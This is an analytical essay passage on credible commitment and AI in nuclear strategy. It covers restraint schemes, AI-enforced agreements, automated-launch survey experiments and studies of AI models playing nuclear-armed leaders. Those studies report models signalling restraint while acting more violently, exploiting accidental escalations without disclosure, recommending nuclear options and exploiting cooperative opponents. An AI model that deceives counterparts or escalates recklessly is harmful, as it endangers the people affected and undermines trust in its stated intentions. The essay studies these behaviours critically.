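Governments may also need to bind themselves over AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States that seems likely to build AI so powerful that it could threaten other states' survival. Because a rival that fears this might attack first, they ask how Washington could convincingly promise not to use such an advantage. This differs from the problem a tripwire addresses, which is how to make a promise to fight believable.

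Unlike in the earlier example of the military base, sinking costs would not show whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 100, and an aggressive American government would gain 1,000 from crushing its rivals. A restrained government would pay up to 100 to avoid the war, and an aggressive one would pay up to 1,100 to avoid it and crush them later. The aggressive government would therefore accept any expense that the restrained one would. Tying hands could work, but only if breaking the promise cost more than 1,000. A penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer. The next president might also want different things.

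Patell and Guest sketch some unusual remedies. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, or a switch that cuts the power to its military data centres if Washington strikes first. But an adversary might try to trigger the switch with false evidence, and Washington might secretly build weapons without such limits. AI systems could refuse to help build successors that lack the restrictions, but Patell and Guest warn that the same technique could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

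They are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what will happen. Suppose that a rival would lose 100 in a preventive war and 1,000 if the United States crushed it. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it attacks unless it is at least 90 per cent confident that the Americans will show restraint. If it sees only a 30 per cent chance of that advantage, about 67 per cent confidence is enough to keep it from attacking. Even that much confidence would be hard to create, because a promise of restraint has to reassure an enemy, and Healey thought that reassuring even allies was much harder than deterring enemies.

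### The case for early agreements

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. In its essay's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each. If both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much to them as a certain 100 units, and the agreement gives each of them fifty times that. A side that is more than about 92 per cent sure of winning will refuse an even split.

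This argument supports early binding, but not the kind that causes a commitment race. The two governments would commit together to shares both had accepted, so neither could discover too late that the other had made an incompatible demand. They would still have to enforce the agreement once one of them could profit by breaking it. Forethought suggests enforcing it with AI systems that uphold the terms even against the government that built them, or with a force that both countries create and neither controls. It admits that each side might struggle to verify what the other's systems would do.

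Forethought also worries that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. It suggests limits on how much anyone can sign away, and clauses that cancel an agreement if a later AI, chosen in advance, judges it ill-conceived. An agreement might also cover only resources likely to be useful within about twenty years, with further negotiations near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctica would be. But when an agreement is about to expire, both sides have a reason to race for a stronger position before the new talks.

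## Experiments on automated threats and on AI models in simulated crises

Most writing about machines and commitments is theory, but political scientists have begun to test parts of it. Some have asked people whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a computer would carry it out. Others have had AI models play the leaders of nuclear powers and recorded what the models did.

### Dead Hand and the refusal to automate

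A computer that launched nuclear missiles by itself would bind a government far more tightly than a garrison would, because its program need not stop it from launching a suicidal attack. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter (2025) finds that no state has given a computer this power and that states are deeply averse to doing so, and predicts that artificial intelligence will not overcome this aversion.

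The apparent exception is the Soviet Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had switched the system on, sensors monitored Soviet territory for the radiation, tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still reach the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

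Blair (2014) writes that Perimeter "automated retaliation", and a RAND report on the Russia Matters website calls it an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. Reiter denies that it gave computers the ability to start a nuclear war. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the system could bypass the Kremlin but still needed a person in the bunker to act, and only after a nuclear weapon had gone off on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so its leaders can hardly have built it to make their threats more believable. They wanted to be sure of retaliation if an American first strike killed them.

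Governments have good reason to keep a person involved in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on. An automatic launcher connected to the same system might have fired. Governments have recently begun to put their refusal to automate nuclear launches in writing. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the American defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority over such decisions.

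### Facing a threat from a machine

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. Their British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

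| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

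The second public sample read softer wording, which left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

The first sample gives the best support for Schelling. Twenty per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying the threat, whichever version they had read.

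The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate when nobody could reason with the other side, or that they thought they could more easily justify to voters a decision to back down. If the second explanation is right, automation gave the MPs an excuse without making the threat more believable, though an excuse can still matter if it makes backing down look less like submission.

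Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government would be very unlikely to show an enemy the source code, and that if automated threats work, governments have a reason to bluff about having them. They call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest".

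A rough calculation suggests why a government might still refuse to automate. Suppose that the government making the threat values Estonia at 10 and avoiding a nuclear war at 10,000, and that automation raises the chance of the other side backing down by nine percentage points. That increase is generous, since the MPs were answering a survey. The added chance of success is worth 0.9, so automation is worthwhile only if it adds less than about one chance in 11,000 of nuclear war. False alarms alone could add more than that, and the machine would also fire if NATO came to Estonia's aid anyway. The experiments are compatible with Reiter's finding, because automation may make threats somewhat more effective and still be a very bad choice.

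They also show how a binding threat can help an aggressor. The garrison in West Berlin protected people from conquest, whereas Putin's machine would make a conquest he has already completed much harder to reverse.

In a further version of the experiment, Russia made only a vague nuclear threat, which participants found less credible than either explicit threat. An earlier draft of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), cites American survey experiments in which people punished leaders for failing to carry out explicit nuclear threats but not vague ones. This supports Schelling's view that a commitment needs clear limits.

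### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

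On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and, separately, its actual move. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear moves also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating further by accident, and only the side responsible was told when this happened.

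No model could bind itself to a course of action, because each was free to choose any action on any turn, regardless of what it had announced. Failing to follow through damaged only its reputation. The games therefore test whether reputation makes threats effective, but provide little evidence about whether giving up the freedom to choose does so.

### Credibility and escalation

Payne concludes that when both sides were highly credible, conflict sped up. The evidence is the three games in which a model played itself.

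| Players | Mutual credibility | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These games don't support the conclusion. The two high-credibility pairs played the shortest and longest of the three games, and the low-credibility pair was the first to make a nuclear move. The GPT-5.2 players announced that they were considering nuclear weapons but went no further. With only one game per pair, the differences could easily reflect the models' other tendencies.

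The games between different models are more informative. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible in 51 per cent of their assessments, the best score of the three, yet it lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline. It usually announced restraint and then kept to it, so its rivals learned that they could safely escalate. Claude won all six of its games under the same conditions. At low levels of violence its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but most of its more serious moves were more violent than it had announced.

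Payne presents GPT-5.2's losses as a challenge to classical deterrence theory, but they fit Schelling's argument well. Schelling wanted governments to make particular threats believable, and a reputation for keeping one's word does not help someone who has said they will hold back.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in all of them. In one, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes on the 19th, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. The deadline games also used different scenarios, such as a threatened coup, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, Gemini's mistake shows the danger of predicting what an AI will do under new conditions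 from its past conduct. A commitment that others could inspect might have served both sides better.

### Threats that did not make the other side back down

The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and their rivals de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. Payne counts the other 208 as failures and concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. But the 208 include every case in which the rival stayed at the same level. If a government warns an enemy not to go further and the enemy stays where it is, the threat has worked, so Payne's count mixes successes with the cases in which the rival escalated.

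GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out. The low success rate therefore mostly reflects how rivals treat threats from a player that seldom follows through, a result Schelling would have expected.

Using nuclear weapons did not work much better. Rivals de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after nuclear moves of any kind, including signals. For moves at least as severe as a limited nuclear strike, Payne gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. But bombing a rival to gain territory is compellence, which Schelling thought harder than deterrence.

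### Why no model gave way

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was to send all their forces back to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their choices. Payne classes this as a return to the status quo, although in a real crisis it could be a large concession.

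Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that they were playing to win. Less violent choices generally lost territory, and deaths did not affect the score. The prompts also included warnings against weakness. In one scenario, allies would defect if a leader backed down. In another, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. The only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war came from Gemini, in a scenario where it had been told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

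This limits what the games can show about deterrence. By Schelling's formula, an attacker that would lose only as much as it hoped to gain holds back only if it sees at least an even chance of war. Payne's players lost soldiers and weapons in a nuclear exchange but could still win afterwards, so even a fully credible threat could do little to deter them.

The findings on accidents are harder to dismiss. Accidental escalations happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its rival that one was unintended, though the prompts had invited the models to consider doing so. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Schelling expected a shared risk of losing control to make both sides careful, but the models discussed how to exploit the confusion.

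### Single decisions without a score

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models for advice on single decisions rather than having them compete. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models answered each version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

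In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

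This looks very different from Payne's games, 95 per cent of which involved at least one nuclear strike. Part of the gap arises because an average game contained about 31 choices. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include one. The rest may come from Payne's scoring, the back-and-forth between players or the different mix of models. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models does not explain the whole difference.

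The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences between the two countries' policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models, by four to eight percentage points.

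Jensen and colleagues describe similar problems in earlier work. In one study, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The benchmark itself includes no human answers, so it cannot show whether the models it tested were more aggressive than people would have been.

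### From role-play to conduct

All these models were playing roles, and Payne's instructions even gave the leaders personalities, describing one as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini's statements about using its unpredictability as a weapon partly reflect that description, although the models kept many of the same behaviors when they switched sides. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released much stronger models since.

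The results still matter even if the models were play-acting. A company that sends an AI agent to negotiate will also give it a role, a goal and perhaps a deadline. If a score that ignores the damage makes a model reckless in a game, a badly chosen goal could do the same in a real negotiation. In an earlier tournament, Payne and a colleague found consistent differences between models even without a war story. Over nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so hurt them.

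No AI in these experiments could lock in a demand, so they do not test the commitment race directly. The closest evidence comes from a small check by Jensen and colleagues, who let the models reject the listed answers and propose their own. In 14 of 24 responses on arms control, the models rejected both listed options, to cooperate or not, and proposed conditional cooperation instead. Those responses came from only three prompts, and the models were advising governments rather than bargaining for themselves.
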